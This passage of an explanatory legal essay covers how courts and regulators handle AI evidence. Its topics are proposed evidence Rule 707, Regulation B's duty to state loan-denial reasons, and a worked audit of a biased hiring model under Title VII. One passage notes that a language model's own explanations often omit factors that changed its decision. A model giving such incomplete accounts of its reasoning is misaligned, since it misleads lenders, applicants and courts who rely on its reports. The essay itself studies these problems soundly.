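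The revised draft would usually require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate. The accompanying note advises judges to consider whether the training data represent the people concerned, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not proved the method reliable. An expert could still overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies.

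The rule is a long way from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that the committee chose to consult technology experts before seeking more public comment, and that its parent committee took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The headline of a later report, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, suggests little progress.

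Critics disagree about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness told the committee that a January 2026 search had found no case in which anyone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

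Rule 707 would probably matter little to rejected applicants. They would offer a model's score to prove what the software did, not as an expert opinion that they were unsuitable. Their auditor would normally testify as an expert, so Rule 702 would already apply. The new rule might matter more to an employer that wanted to explain a rejection with a language model's written reasons.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

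Lending law already requires lenders to state what they relied on. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if its link to repayment is unclear. But it doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant. The duty therefore covers only which factors the lender relied on. A letter that names a forbidden feature would still be evidence against the lender.

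The commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons for denying an applicant under a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of people who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
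| Existing debt | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Time at current address | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 70 |

The applicant falls furthest short on time in the job (by 10 points) when compared with people who only just passed, and on debt (by 12 points) when compared with all applicants. The commentary allows either answer, although they might lead the applicant to do different things before applying again. For a scorecard like this, the shortfalls from the average of all applicants are the same size as the features' Shapley values, so the law has long accepted a simple form of feature attribution.

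A language model has no list of points to compare, so a lender using such a model would have to find the real reasons for a decision another way. Relying on the model's own explanation would be risky, because these explanations often omit factors that changed the decision.

### One hiring model, from start to finish

Suppose a state benefits agency uses a language model to choose which applicants for clerical jobs to interview. Last year the model selected 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 380 of 1,000 Black applicants. The selection rate for Black applicants was 76% of the rate for white applicants, which fails the four-fifths rule, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

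An auditor tests 2,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Only the white applicant succeeds in 50 pairs, and only the Black applicant succeeds in 46. The difference is not statistically significant. A test of this size could easily miss an effect of less than about 1.4 percentage points, but names are very unlikely to explain most of a 12-point gap.

The auditor then examines the model's internal states and finds a component that is active when a résumé lists a two-year college. When the auditor switches this component off, the model selects 51% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants. Random edits of the same size barely change either selection rate. The component is equally active for Black and white graduates of two-year colleges, and inactive for applicants with four-year degrees from historically Black universities. It therefore seems to represent the type of college,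 not race.

To get this evidence admitted, the auditor describes the random edits and shows that the result also holds for résumés not used to find the component. When the agency's lawyers ask about false alarms, the auditor can say how often the method was wrong on copies of the model trained with and without a planted preference.

The agency has performance ratings for 600 clerks it hired before it had the model. The model's AUC for predicting good ratings is 0.66 whether the component is on or off, so the type of college seems to add nothing. But the supervisors who gave the ratings may have been biased, and 600 clerks may be too few to detect a small loss of accuracy.

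The agency would probably win an equal-protection case. It could say that finishing a four-year degree shows persistence, and it wouldn't matter that the validation study found no benefit. The result could change if emails showed that officials had kept the component because it excluded Black applicants.

Title VII also binds the agency. A disparate-treatment claim would probably fail, because the auditor found no sign that the model relied on race and there is no evidence that anyone intended to exclude Black applicants. An applicant bringing a disparate-impact claim can name the score as the challenged practice and point to the ratio of 0.76. The agency can answer that its scores predict performance, although they don't predict it very well. That answer would easily satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, but a stricter court might require more.

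The applicant's best argument is that the agency could use the edited model, which seems to be as accurate as the original, costs almost nothing extra and raises the ratio to 0.90. An employer loses at this step if it "refuses to adopt" such an alternative, so the applicant should send the agency the auditor's report and ask it to switch. On the Office's reading, the agency might still win by arguing that the edited model's accuracy is reasonably debatable.

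If the component had represented race instead, the applicant would have a serious disparate-treatment claim and an argument for strict scrutiny. The agency couldn't defend itself by showing that race made the scores more accurate.

The table lists what each kind of evidence can help prove. It has no column for whether using a feature is lawful, because that depends on which legal rule the court applies to the facts.

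| Evidence | Unequal effect | Reliance on a feature | Feature serves the aim | Human purpose | Less harmful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | yes | no | no | only if extreme, or with other evidence | by comparing versions |
| Counterfactual test | on test cases | yes, for the cue changed | no | no | no |
| Feature attribution | no | suggests what to test | no | no | suggests what to remove |
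| Probe | no | no, only that the model encodes it | no | no | no |
| Edit to internal states | by comparing results before and after | yes, if the edit is specific | no | no | yes, with a validation study |
| Validation study | no | no | yes | no | shows whether it works as well |
| Emails and design records | no | shows what people meant to include | shows the stated aim | yes | shows whether the employer refused it |
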